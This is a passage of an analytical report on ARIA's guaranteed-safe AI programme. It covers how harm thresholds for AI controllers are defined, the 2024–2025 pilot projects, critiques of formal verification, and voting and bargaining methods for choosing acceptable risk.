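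The reply doesn't work for Dalrymple's formula, which uses a fixed threshold instead of Richens and colleagues' trade-off. Treatment 2 would exceed a limit of one in 10,000 by a factor of a thousand, however many lives it saved. His separate specification of success at the task would rule out the idle controller, but Treatment 2 would still fail the harm limit.

### Disputes about counterfactual harm

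The 10% in the table depends on an assumption that no ordinary trial could confirm. A trial would show that 80% of patients recover with Treatment 2 and 50% without it. Given those rates, the counterfactual harm could be zero, if the treatment kills only people who would have died anyway, or 20%, if it kills only people who would have recovered without it. A trial can't distinguish these cases because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Incident statistics for a grid have the same limitation.

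Medical statisticians have argued over whether such a quantity should guide treatment at all. As Beckers and colleagues recount, Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive. Mueller and Pearl want to give harm more weight than benefit, in the spirit of "first do no harm". Write $B$ for the event that a patient recovers only if treated, and $H$ for the event that the patient recovers only if left alone. Their rule appears to be to treat when

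$$P(B)>(1+\lambda)\,P(H)\qquad\text{for some }\lambda\ge 0.$$

The average effect equals $P(B)-P(H)$, so the usual rule is the case $\lambda=0$. For Treatment 2, the average effect is 0.3 whatever the value of $P(H)$. If $P(H)$ is 10%, $P(B)$ must be 40%, and the rule recommends treatment for any $\lambda$ below 3. If $P(H)$ is 20%, $P(B)$ must be 50%, and $\lambda$ must be below 1.5.

Someone who distrusts counterfactuals can fairly object that the trial measured only the average effect. But the average doesn't show whether the treatment kills people who would otherwise have lived, which patients care about, and knowing how the treatment works can narrow the range of possible harm. This argument for counterfactuals is stronger for grids than for medicine, because a grid's world model can simulate what happens with and without an action, while biologists have no comparable model of an individual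 patient.

Beckers and colleagues prove that, under the causal definition, deciding whether an action harmed someone is DP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP. The time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 1,000 homes that are each on or off, there are $2^{1000}$ sets of facts that the test could hold fixed. They expect small models and symmetries to keep real cases manageable, and they note that the plain but-for test is much easier. A grid team would have to apply the causal test to a great many possible evenings, by proof or by estimate, which is a reason to keep the simpler comparison even though it overlooks pre-emption.

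Beckers and colleagues quote a more basic complaint from the philosopher Ben Bradley, who calls the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it with better-behaved notions. They answer that their definition handles the known counterexamples, but it does so partly through the default utility, which somebody has to choose. In one of their examples, a medicine keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5), while surgery restores full health (utility 1) but has a small probability $p$ of killing the patient (utility 0). If the default is full health, the medicine does harm of 0.5 and surgery does expected harm of only $p$. If the patient has got used to life on the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and surgery does expected harm of $0.5p$. The less harmful option switches from surgery to the medicine, although the medical facts are the same.

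The paper cites an experiment by Rigoli and colleagues in which people chose differently between identical gambles after hearing that they were in a low-value or a high-value context. A shifting default would explain this, but the paper acknowledges that a change in the utility function would too. It leaves the question of which factors should set the default to future empirical and philosophical work. Anyone writing a grid specification would have to decide without that work whether the default is an uninterrupted supply or the few hours of outage a year that rural customers may be used to.

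Beckers and colleagues also reject simply adding up harm across people. If a policy harms 1,000 people out of 100,000, it matters whether they are spread randomly through the population or all come from one poor community. They propose naming the groups that need protection in advance and adding a penalty $\alpha$ whenever a group's average harm exceeds the population's by more than $\beta$. In the town of 1,000 homes, disconnecting 400 gives an average harm of 0.4. If 90 of those homes are in one estate of 100, the estate's average is 0.9, so the penalty applies if $\beta$ is below 0.5. The 2024 formula has no such penalty, so the same estate could lose power every time.

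### Unknowns without probabilities

All these calculations need probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty nobody can supply them, so whether a controller is judged harmful may depend on a guess.

Suppose a factory has agreed to cut its demand in an emergency but has never had to. If it makes the cut, the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would otherwise be safe is 0.00002. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.0003. An analyst who believes the factory is 90% reliable gets an average of 0.000048, which is within the limit of 0.0001, so the controller passes. An analyst who believes it is 50% reliable gets 0.00016, and the controller fails. The controller passes only if the factory is at least about 71% reliable, and neither analyst has evidence that could show whether it is. A worst-case rule uses 0.0003, so the controller fails whatever anyone believes about the factory.

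*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes a similar choice between theories of how the world works, each of which predicts a probability of harm. Averaging the predictions gives every theory equal weight. Taking the highest prediction gives an upper limit on the true probability, provided that one of the theories is correct. However, one far-fetched theory can then block an action that is safe according to all the others.

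A worst-case calculation also covers only the possibilities included in the model. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for advanced AI, describes a deeper problem, "radical uncertainty", in which people can't even conceive of all the relevant events. If the grid's modellers never considered that the factory might raise its demand in an emergency, the worst-case bound offers no protection against it.

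### Regret and the cupcake robot

Regret is a less pessimistic way to handle missing probabilities. An action's regret is the difference between its result and the best result any available action would have achieved in the same circumstances. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2012) gives the example of a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. If the stairs were ten feet high, one cupcake is broken, which the client will tolerate, but if they were fifteen feet high, ten are broken, which the client won't. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or stop and check the box, which reduces utility by 4,999 units.

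| Action | Utility, one broken | Utility, ten broken | Regret, one broken | Regret, ten broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

The action that maximises expected utility changes with small shifts in probability. At even odds the robot should check, but it should go back if the higher stairs have a probability of 51%, and continue if the lower stairs have that probability. Halpern and Leung argue that having no idea which hypothesis is true is very different from believing that both are equally likely. If only the worst possible utility counts, the robot should go back, because going back never scores below zero. To minimise its largest possible regret, it should check, which limits the regret to 4,999, compared with up to 10,000 for either of the other actions.

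The "weighted" in the title deals with evidence. Each hypothesis, which is a set of probabilities for the possible states, gets a weight between 0 and 1. The robot multiplies the expected regret under each hypothesis by that weight and picks the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest. After an observation $E$, hypotheses that started with equal weights get the new weights

$$\alpha_{\Pr}=\frac{\Pr(E)}{\sup_{\Pr'}\Pr'(E)},$$

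so the hypothesis that best predicted the observation has weight 1 and the others have less.

Suppose a passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of this is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight of the ten-cupcake hypothesis drops to about 0.39. The largest weighted regret is now about 3,900 for continuing, 4,999 for checking and 10,000 for going back, so the robot should continue. If the robot had kept both hypotheses without weights, the report would have made no difference, because it doesn't change the number of broken cupcakes under either hypothesis.

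For the 1,000 homes, regret compares the outcome with the best possible one instead of with doing nothing. If perfect dispatch would have disconnected only 20 homes, the AI that disconnected 400 has a regret of 380. An idle controller that let all 1,000 lose power has a regret of 980, so inaction no longer gets a perfect score. But regret depends on the available actions, as Halpern and Leung point out. If the network company installs another battery that the AI can use, the best possible result may improve, and a controller that behaves exactly as before can exceed a limit on regret that it previously met.

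Halpern and Leung consider their method of updating the weights appropriate only if the same probabilities generate all the observations. Repeated readings from a wind farm may roughly meet this condition over a short period. But the factory's response to minor shortages may be a poor guide to what it would do in a severe one, so lowering the weight of the bad hypothesis after a few good responses could be a mistake. Dalrymple says a specification should be able to express regret, but he sets no limit on it and does not say who should choose the hypotheses.

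## August 2024: which harms qualified and who drafted them

Dalrymple's formulas left specialists in each domain to decide what counts as harm and how much to tolerate. ARIA began recruiting those specialists on 7 August 2024, when it opened Dalrymple's call for proposals in the applications area. It offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for pilots of 12 to 15 months. It also planned a second phase, later cancelled, that would have given roughly £8 million more to two to four teams. ARIA also wanted to disprove the claim that guaranteed-safe AI would add no economic value beyond what mainstream AI offers.

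### The criteria as a filter on harms

ARIA chose domains using nearly the same criteria that Dalrymple had given in his thesis. The criteria apply to whole domains, but they also favour harms that people working in those domains can measure.

ARIA wanted domains that are "known in principle", and a team that applied the same standard to each harm would leave some harms out. If an evening blackout damaged a transformer and left an elderly man alone and afraid in the dark, the team would specify the damage to the transformer but not the man's fear. Engineers agree on how a transformer overheats and can measure its temperature, but nobody has a comparable model or record of his fear.

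The predictability requirement excludes fewer harms. ARIA ruled out domains dominated by sensitivity to initial conditions, but a team can predict how often a harm occurs without predicting who suffers it. An engineer may know that a power cable fails about once in twenty years without knowing who will be in a lift when it does. The world model can choose the lift's passengers at random if somebody has data on how people use lifts, but a network company probably doesn't.

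ARIA also required an existing method of prediction or control to compare the new system with. This favours harms that operators already record, such as how many customers lose power and for how long, over harms they don't, such as falls in the dark. It also adds current operations as a second baseline, alongside the one in Dalrymple's harm formula, which compares the AI with doing nothing. A controller could halve today's number of outages and still break the harm limit, if some of the remaining outages hit homes that would have kept their power had it done nothing.

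To qualify, a domain had to involve "safety-critical or mission-critical" work in which lack of trust was the obstacle to automation. Including mission-critical work allowed domains where the operator bears the main loss, for instance when a firm's orders go astray. Deployment also had to be worth billions of pounds in total, so a deadly hazard in a small industry would not have qualified.

To address bias, ARIA accepted clean data, a plan for dealing with the problem, or the argument that there was no reason to expect language models trained on internet text to introduce bias. All three concern what goes into the model, and none limits how unevenly the resulting harm may fall. Suppose a city's inspectors visit bridges in rich districts more often because residents there complain more. Correcting the records for missed inspections would remove that bias. An AI that then minimised total cost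 might still repair the busiest bridges first and leave people in a poor district with the riskiest ones.

ARIA seems to have treated the criteria as a guide. The areas it was exploring included weather prediction, a standard example of sensitivity to initial conditions, and robots in human environments, where much depends on how people behave. ARIA considered verified software highly suitable for a simplified version of the workflow, but left it out because AI researchers already regarded such work as possible and valuable. The first round therefore did not cover harm from security flaws in software, which became a priority only after the programme changed direction.

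### Harm from within the system

Dalrymple focuses on harm "caused from within the system itself", and what this excludes depends on what "the system" means. A transformer that fails from old age is an outside event if the system is only the AI controller, but part of the system if it is the whole grid. On either reading, storms, sabotage, intruders who falsify meter readings and changes in people's habits come from outside. For example, households might sell their emergency generators because the AI has made the supply so reliable, and then suffer more in the next blackout.

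An AI controller can cause harm through its response to an outside event. Suppose a storm brings down one power line and the controller reacts by overloading another, which then fails. The do-nothing comparison correctly attributes only the second outage to the controller, provided the world model includes storms. A team that read the instruction as permission to ignore storms would never test how the controller reacts to them. It makes more sense to keep outside events in the model and count against the AI only the harm that its response adds.

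The modeller can handle an intruder the same way, by treating the false meter readings as unknowns without probabilities and requiring the limit to hold for all of them. But someone has to decide how many meters the intruder can reach, because a controller that may be able to handle one false reading probably cannot meet any useful limit if every reading is false.

Misuse is harder to classify. If an operator orders the AI to cut off a district's power and it obeys, the outage counts as harm under the 2024 formula, because the district would have kept its power had the AI done nothing. But a person made the decision, so a specification that covered only harm originating in the AI would exclude the outage.

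### Public health instead of profit

ARIA listed twenty broad areas of application in the call. The only one for which it stated whose outcomes the specification should reflect was supply chains for vaccines and drugs, where it wanted specifications "informed by public-health outcomes rather than by profits". It set no such condition for ordinary supply chains.

The condition can reverse a decision. Suppose a refrigerated van can carry either 1,000 doses of a hay fever treatment, at a profit of £40 a dose, or 1,000 doses of an antibiotic, at a profit of £2 a dose. A controller that maximises profit sends the hay fever treatment and earns £40,000 instead of £2,000. A limit on late deliveries would not change this choice, because 1,000 doses arrive late either way. If the delay would seriously harm 20 of the patients who need the antibiotic and none of the hay fever patients, a specification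 based on health requires the van to carry the antibiotic.

That specification is also the most difficult to write. The distributor knows when each pallet arrives, but may not know which patients missed a dose or whether their doctors found a substitute. ARIA's preference for measurable phenomena is therefore a reason to count deliveries, while its remark about public health is a reason to count patients. The phrase "informed by" doesn't specify how much weight the patients should get.

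### Product developers and their customers

ARIA gave the drafting to product developers, who could be start-ups, large companies, universities or operators with their own research teams. It also invited applications from end users, who would supply data, describe how they currently operate and comment on the developers' drafts. In the first phase, developers would write models and specifications by hand or adopt existing ones. Teams in the second phase would get AI tools for this work.

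ARIA planned to use the drafts as benchmarks for the entire programme and to tailor its AI systems to the problems they described. If every team left out a harm, the researchers building those systems would have no test for it.

Developers also had to arrange their problems as a curriculum, from simple to complex. For a grid, this might begin with one battery and one line, then move to a street and finally a region. The simplest model may contain no customers, so the only harm it can represent is damage to equipment. A limit on line loading still works mathematically at the scale of a region, so a team has to add people deliberately as the problems grow.

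ARIA used "end users" to mean organisations, such as a network company or a hospital group. Patients and householders, who are the customers of those organisations, had no role in the drafting. The call required applicants to identify major ethical, legal and regulatory risks and plan how to reduce them, but not to consult the people who would suffer the harm. ARIA had assigned public deliberation to another part of the programme, for which it had not yet invited proposals.

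It makes sense to start with operators because they know how their systems fail and are often legally responsible for the results. But their interests cover only some of the harms. A developer can certify a product more easily if harm is defined narrowly. An operator buying the product will resist a definition that leaves out harms it would have to pay for, such as a burnt-out transformer, but has less reason to object when the omitted harms fall on others.

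Members of the public may not be able to read a specification to check which harms the certificate covers. Dalrymple would agree with each team what it could share, and participants could not pass on anything marked "Specification information" outside the programme without permission from its source. Teams would own the domain-specific models they made. Secrecy can be justified, since a detailed grid model would help a saboteur and a company's stock levels would help its competitors.

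### The pilots

ARIA funded nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Oxford led two of them. The University of York announced its project in *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025). Mind Foundry, an AI company working with the engineering firm WSP, described another in *Digital Custodians for Ageing Infrastructure*. ARIA's programme page features a supply-chain project by HASH, a start-up. The table covers these five projects. The programme's pilots also included work on clinical trials.

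| Pilot and team | Domain | Harm named in these descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| SAGEflex, University of Oxford | electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the grid | none |
| BPAI, University of Oxford | AI that runs or analyses business processes | none |
| SAFER-ADS, University of York | automated driving, in simulation | collisions, through a past example |
| Digital Custodians, Mind Foundry and WSP | maintenance of ageing bridges and other structures | structural failure, lost transport links |
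| SAILS, HASH | supply chains for medicines | none, though one aim is to deliver more drugs on time |

None of the five descriptions includes a maximum probability of harm. They are mostly announcements, and SAGEflex promised to develop "rigorous safety specifications" later. As of June 2026, ARIA's page of funded projects named the theory teams but none of the pilots, which makes the pilots harder to trace.

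The business-process pilot is an example of choosing a method before specifying a harm. Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker's team planned to use PRISM, software that calculates the probability that a system described by a probabilistic model will reach a given state. That state could be "a customer's refund is late" or, in a hospital, "nobody has seen an urgent patient within an hour". PRISM calculates both probabilities in the same way, so the user defines the harm by choosing the state.

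For bridges, the harm is clearly failure, but a limit on it must specify whether it applies to each structure or to all of them together. Mind Foundry says Britain's roads and railways have 100,000 bridges and structures. A limit of one failure in 10,000 per structure per year would allow an average of ten failures a year across the country, whereas the same limit on any failure anywhere would allow an average of one every 10,000 years. The project's steering committee has seven members, including professors of machine learning, an executive from WSP and engineers from Leeds City Council and Network Rail. They are well placed to say how a bridge fails, but how many failures the people who cross it should tolerate is a separate question, and no member's role is to represent those people.

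### From hazards to requirements in automated driving

SAFER-ADS, which received £460,000, has the most established method to draw on. Simon Burton's team at York planned to simulate real driving situations and study what happens when engineers extend safety assurance from narrow components, such as an object classifier, to AI with a much broader role. The team would also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The case had to be compatible with current automotive standards.

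The University of York's announcement does not explain how the team derives its requirements, but those standards start from hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways a vehicle could hurt someone and work back from each to what the vehicle must do. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a car's electronics, rates each hazardous event by the severity of the injury, how often the driving situation arises and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. These ratings determine how rigorous the engineering must be. The standard therefore accounts for severity, which the 2024 formula leaves out, but it sorts severity into categories and does not require a proof.

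The vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) illustrates the first steps for automated vehicles. Its engineers define the conditions in which the vehicle may operate, what it must be able to do and which equipment must be free of faults. They then identify hazards to road users, such as a collision with a moving or stationary object, and set a safety goal for each.

From there, the work becomes more mathematical. Suppose the goal is never to hit a pedestrian who is standing in the road. A car travelling at speed $v$, which takes time $t$ to react and then brakes at rate $a$, must detect the pedestrian at a distance of at least

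$$d = vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second), with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, $d$ is about 19.5 metres. On a wet road, where the car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it is about 29 metres. This turns the goal for what happens on the road into a requirement on the detector, and the engineers can set a limit on how often it may miss someone within that range.

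Hazard analysis also avoids a weakness of the do-nothing comparison. If the AI in a car on a motorway did nothing, the car would soon crash. The 2024 formula would therefore not count a collision caused by the AI's bad driving if the do-nothing crash would have hurt the same people. An engineer who starts from the hazard counts every collision. A specification could get a similar result by choosing "stop safely at the roadside" as its baseline instead of "do nothing".

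The weakness of hazard analysis is that it protects people only from hazards somebody has thought to list, and engineers trained to look for collisions may leave out a harm such as a blocked ambulance route. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins, 2025) surveys work on writing such requirements. Sepeedeh Shahbeigi is also a member of the SAFER-ADS team.

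### Whether anyone can model physical harm

Critics of the whole approach also use automated driving as a test case. Two weeks after ARIA opened its call, Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that nobody would soon prove strong guarantees about what AI does in the physical world. Carmakers have strong reasons to want such proofs, since lives are at risk and they have invested heavily, yet no automated car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Engineers do prove properties of the car's software, but their models of the road are rough approximations.

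Dickson makes the same point with NASA's Perseverance rover. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If those figures held for a new mission and the shares added up, perfect software would reduce the probability of failure from 50% to 40%.

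His other objections concern complexity and data. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of what it does in a human body. In 2022 the most advanced cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A modeller would also need to know the body's initial state, and a team at Google took years to map one-millionth of a brain. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that the required biology would take something like a thousand years of progress.

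One reader of Dickson's post objected that advocates of formal proof had asked for something narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. That guarantee requires only a list and a check on the machine's output. The objection is fair, but the machine could still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied under Dickson's post. He argued that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify whatever system they are given. He added that physicists already have a complete formal account of everyday phenomena, and that engineers have formal models and design rules based on it. He expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, so that verification would take few resources.

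The argument about design is the most useful of these for a power grid. A company can install a relay that disconnects a line before it overheats, and the proof then has to cover only the relay's behaviour, not every command the AI might send. The appeal to fundamental physics adds little, since no engineer derives a transformer's behaviour from particle physics. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that engineers use local approximations and overbuild to allow for what these miss. A better theorem prover would find proofs about a model faster, but this doesn't address Dickson's main worry, which is whether the model is true.

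Another commenter argued that a programmer can prove her software does what it should, but to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server, she would first have to write down every way the rest of the world could come to harm. Answering a related question, Omohundro limited the goal to proving that infrastructure resists specified kinds of attack, rather than proving that an AI never does harm anywhere. A grid team has to limit its goal in the same way, so its certificate covers only the harms in its specification.

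Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical, partly because even simplified kinds of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, so the time they take probably grows exponentially in the worst case. This is less damaging to Dalrymple's workflow because the workflow relies on proofs being easier to check than to find, and a "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem always has a certificate that a computer can check quickly.

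ARIA's criteria address much of what Dickson says about complexity and data, mostly by excluding the domains where his objections hold. They rule out domains whose science is unsettled or whose initial state nobody can measure, including his examples of DNA and the brain. This also excludes many of the dangers that worry people most about advanced AI. Dickson also claims that advocates want guaranteed failure rates of zero, which doesn't fit ARIA's programme. Dalrymple's example tolerates one harmful trajectory in 10,000, and his revised thesis allows some methods that only estimate the risk, which is closer to what Dickson considers reasonable.

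The gap between model and world remains even for a well-understood grid. If $p$ is the proven limit in the model and $\delta$ is the probability that the model fails to describe what really happens, the guaranteed limit in reality is only

$$P(\text{harm})\le p+\delta.$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000 and $\delta$ at one in 100, this comes to 1.01%, almost all of it from doubt about the model. No proof can reduce $\delta$. Engineers have to estimate it by comparing the model with records of the real system, and the criteria help because they favour domains that people can measure and already operate. Drug regulators also rely on evidence of this kind. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark compares the safety limits he wants for AI with those that drug companies must provide, but the drug companies' limits come from trials on patients, not from a simulation of the body.

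The criteria help least with the last step, from a physical event to an injured person. A grid model can predict that a street will lose power. Whether someone there dies depends on their illness, their backup battery and whether a neighbour visits, and Dickson's objections still apply to these factors. A team can estimate deaths and injuries from past outages, or it can treat the loss of power itself as the harm. Claims about power loss are much easier to prove, but the team then has to consider how many deaths an outage causes when it chooses the threshold, instead of in the proof.

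## 2025: who decides how much risk is acceptable

A proof checker can check a system against any well-formed specification, even one that ignores the people who would be harmed. Dalrymple therefore wrote in his first thesis that developing a recipe for certifying AI against "arbitrary specifications" carried a substantial risk, because the people affected might have had too little say in those specifications.

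His remedy was the "sociotechnical gate". The people running it would develop ways for diverse groups to deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks, and suggest bargains where the groups disagreed. They would also make a "go/no-go" decision on every new deployment, release or publication, using the proven bounds to make sure the expected benefits exceeded the expected risks.

That last test could conflict with the deliberation. If a controller saves a region's households £50 million a year and costs one village £10 million in extra outages, it passes the test with a net gain of £40 million, but the village has no reason to agree to it.

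### From a gate to a research area

In its revised thesis, ARIA repositioned this work as "sociotechnical integration", keeping the go/no-go decisions but dropping the clause about benefits exceeding risks. On 15 October 2024 it opened a separate call for the work, offering £3.4 million, about 6% of the programme's budget, to two to six teams for up to 18 months. It planned to spend another £1 million later to evaluate the effects on society, with a further call around late 2026.

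The call listed open problems, including developing tools for public deliberation and bargaining methods for groups with irreconcilable differences. ARIA also wanted ways to elicit "societal risk curves" (FN-curves) from the public. Other problems included how to govern AI developers and how to share the gains if automation puts people out of work.

By then researchers were designing the gate itself. A team could propose a decision-making process that the programme's machine-learning organisation, or a similar one, might write into its bylaws. When ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award, such proposals lost their main intended user. Two years earlier, the plan had been for a body that could stop a deployment, but Ammann's thesis of May 2026 gives the sociotechnical area no go/no-go decisions and lists eliciting and aggregating people's preferences as an open challenge.

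### The six teams

Four of the six teams ARIA funded work on questions other than how much risk is acceptable. The Institute for Law & AI leads a project on AI that follows the law. Researchers at the University of Birmingham and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security study how to verify an AI system's safety while preserving privacy. The Centre for Future Generations works on AI-enabled governance for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Meaning Alignment Institute is trying to build a research field around better formal models of society.

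The other two teams deal directly with specifications and thresholds. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads *Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure*. The foundation says on its website that it designs deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications and coordinates their implementation. It reports no results there and does not name a panel or a threshold.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of the approach. It argues for democratic processes in decisions about AI that affect society as a whole. Its "Democracy Levels" run from minimal consultation to substantive public control. At the lower end, a network company might ask customers about a threshold and then set it as it liked, while at the upper end it would have to use the customers' number. In deliberation, unlike in a survey, participants hear evidence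 and each other's reasons before they answer. A householder might learn, for example, how long a neighbour's ventilator can run on its battery.

Markus Brill leads a project at the University of Warwick, *Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems*, on how to combine the answers people give. His team uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024), which ARIA cites in its call, argues that this field is well placed to deal with conflicting human input to AI.

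### Three groups and one threshold

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes disagreement about how AI should behave as "fundamentally unsolvable" but manageable through procedures that people accept, such as voting. The choice of procedure can change a threshold by a factor of several hundred.

In a hypothetical city, an AI controller might cause a general blackout. Patients on home ventilators would accept a yearly blackout probability of at most $10^{-6}$, other households $10^{-4}$ and factories $10^{-3}$. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each group wants a result as close as possible to its own figure and will misstate that figure if doing so helps.

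| Rule | Threshold from honest answers | Threshold if groups exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest answer | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Median | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| Arithmetic mean | about $3.7\times10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| Geometric mean | about $4.6\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

The arithmetic mean favours the factories, whose answer makes up 91% of the total. They can get exactly the threshold they want by claiming to accept about 0.0029, because

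$$\frac{0.000001+0.0001+0.0029}{3}\approx 0.001 .$$

The patients can barely lower the mean. If they answered zero and the others answered honestly, it would fall by less than a tenth of one per cent. If the patients and the households both answer zero, the factories can still get a mean of $10^{-3}$ by claiming 0.003.

The geometric mean, the cube root of the three answers multiplied together, gives the patients the advantage. They can bring the threshold down to their own $10^{-6}$ by answering $10^{-11}$. The factories cannot exaggerate as much in the other direction because no probability exceeds 1. If they answer 1, the threshold rises only to about $4.6\times10^{-4}$, and the patients can cancel that with a still smaller number. When groups are determined to exaggerate, the geometric mean therefore favours the strictest group, rather than the most lenient one as the arithmetic mean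 does.

The other two rules don't reward exaggeration. Under the median rule, the patients could answer $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-60}$ and the threshold would stay at $10^{-4}$. Under the strictest-answer rule, the patients already get the threshold they want, and nobody else can raise it. But this rule gives each group a veto, because a group that answered zero would rule out every controller with any chance of causing a blackout.

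*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) recommends median-based procedures for numerical thresholds because they limit the effect of outliers and strategic voting. Niclas Boehmer is also a member of the Warwick-led team. The median works well here partly because the options lie on a line and each group prefers numbers closer to its own. When people rank options that have no such order, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

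However, the median depends on how people are grouped. If the factories split into three industries that vote separately, there are five answers and the median rises to $10^{-3}$. Counting each resident instead would give households most of the votes and ventilator patients very few. Bachmann and colleagues think the public should also decide how much weight each group gets, for instance through a council advised by experts. That is reasonable, but someone would still have to choose the council's members.

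The median also does not protect against a change in what people honestly think. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that someone could manipulate a society's values to bias an AI that follows them. In the city, an advertising campaign that persuaded households to accept $10^{-3}$ would raise the median tenfold even if every household answered honestly.

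A vote on one threshold also covers only one kind of harm. If residents separately agree to $10^{-4}$ for each of ten harms, the probability of suffering at least one could be as high as $10^{-3}$, which they might have rejected. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the step of judging whether a system's total risk is acceptable as underdeveloped for the most advanced AI. It is hard to choose a threshold separately from what it measures, since a person may accept $10^{-4}$ for a long power cut but not for a death. Bachmann and colleagues treat choosing metrics and thresholds together as an open problem.

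### What a bargain would need to know

A bargaining solution uses more information than three numbers. The best-known one, by the mathematician John Nash, picks the deal $t$ that maximises

$$\prod_i \big(u_i(t)-d_i\big),$$

where $u_i(t)$ is the value of the deal to group $i$ and $d_i$ is what that group gets if the talks fail. Nash considers only deals that leave no group worse off than failure would. To apply this to the city, let the three thresholds be the only ones on offer, and let failure mean that the city does without the AI. The values below are made up.

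| Deal | Patients | Households | Factories | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold $10^{-4}$ | −2 | 5 | 4 | ruled out |
| Threshold $10^{-4}$, and the others buy the patients backup batteries | 2 | 4 | 3 | 24 |

Without the batteries, the bargain gives the same result as the strictest rule, because if $10^{-6}$ is the highest probability the patients would accept rather than go without the AI, any higher threshold leaves them worse off than no deal, however much everyone else gains. The batteries change the result because they reduce the harm a blackout does to the patients. A method that collects only each group's maximum probability would never find this deal.

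The result also depends on what happens if nobody agrees. If the network company may install the controller at $10^{-3}$ without anyone's consent, the factories have nothing to gain from talks, and the patients bear the risk. The law on who may refuse a deployment can therefore matter more than the formula. Groups also still have reasons to misstate their values. For example, patients who own batteries might not disclose them.

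Collecting stakeholders' values for every possible deal would be laborious. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), which ARIA supported, presents an algorithm that needs only yes or no answers. It proposes a random mixture of systems, such as sending 90% of traffic to a high-performing but risky model and 10% to a robust one, and each stakeholder accepts or rejects it. The goal is to find a mixture that everyone accepts, or to establish that none exists.

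On the grid, a mixture of controllers still has to satisfy the strictest group. If a fast controller has a yearly blackout risk of $10^{-5}$ and a cautious one has a risk of $10^{-7}$, the company could run the fast one on only about one day in eleven to stay within the patients' limit of $10^{-6}$. Mixing helps more when the groups care about different things, for instance when one sets a limit on risk and another sets a minimum level of performance.

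### Letting a minority refuse

The ventilator patients would lose every majority vote to the other residents, but the strictest-answer rule would let the patients overrule everyone else. The Warwick-led project has published a method between these extremes in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026). Each voter values every option and says which ones she finds acceptable. The method then returns all the options to which society consents, which may be several or none, and leaves the final choice among them for later.

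They give three reasons for withholding consent: too few people accept the option, it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority, or a clearly better option exists. For the first two, they recommend what they call the approval-weighted veto core. A group $S$ whose members all reject option $c$ can block it if

$$\frac{|S|}{s_c}>1-\mu\big(B_S(c)\big).$$

Here $|S|$ is the size of the group, $s_c$ is the number of voters who accept $c$, and $\mu(B_S(c))$ is the share of all options that everyone in the group prefers to $c$. A small group can therefore block only the options it likes least, and an option becomes easier to block as fewer voters accept it.

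Suppose 100 residents are choosing among the same three thresholds. Thirty accept only $10^{-6}$ and always prefer a lower threshold to a higher one. The other 70 accept $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ but put $10^{-6}$ last, because a controller that strict would hardly ever act. For $10^{-3}$, the left-hand side is 30/70, or 0.43. The thirty prefer two of the three options to it, so the right-hand side is 0.33 and they can block it. They can't block $10^{-4}$, because they prefer only one option to it, which raises the right-hand side to 0.67. The 70 can easily block $10^{-6}$, which leaves $10^{-4}$ as the only threshold with society's consent. A simple majority vote would have approved $10^{-3}$ as well.

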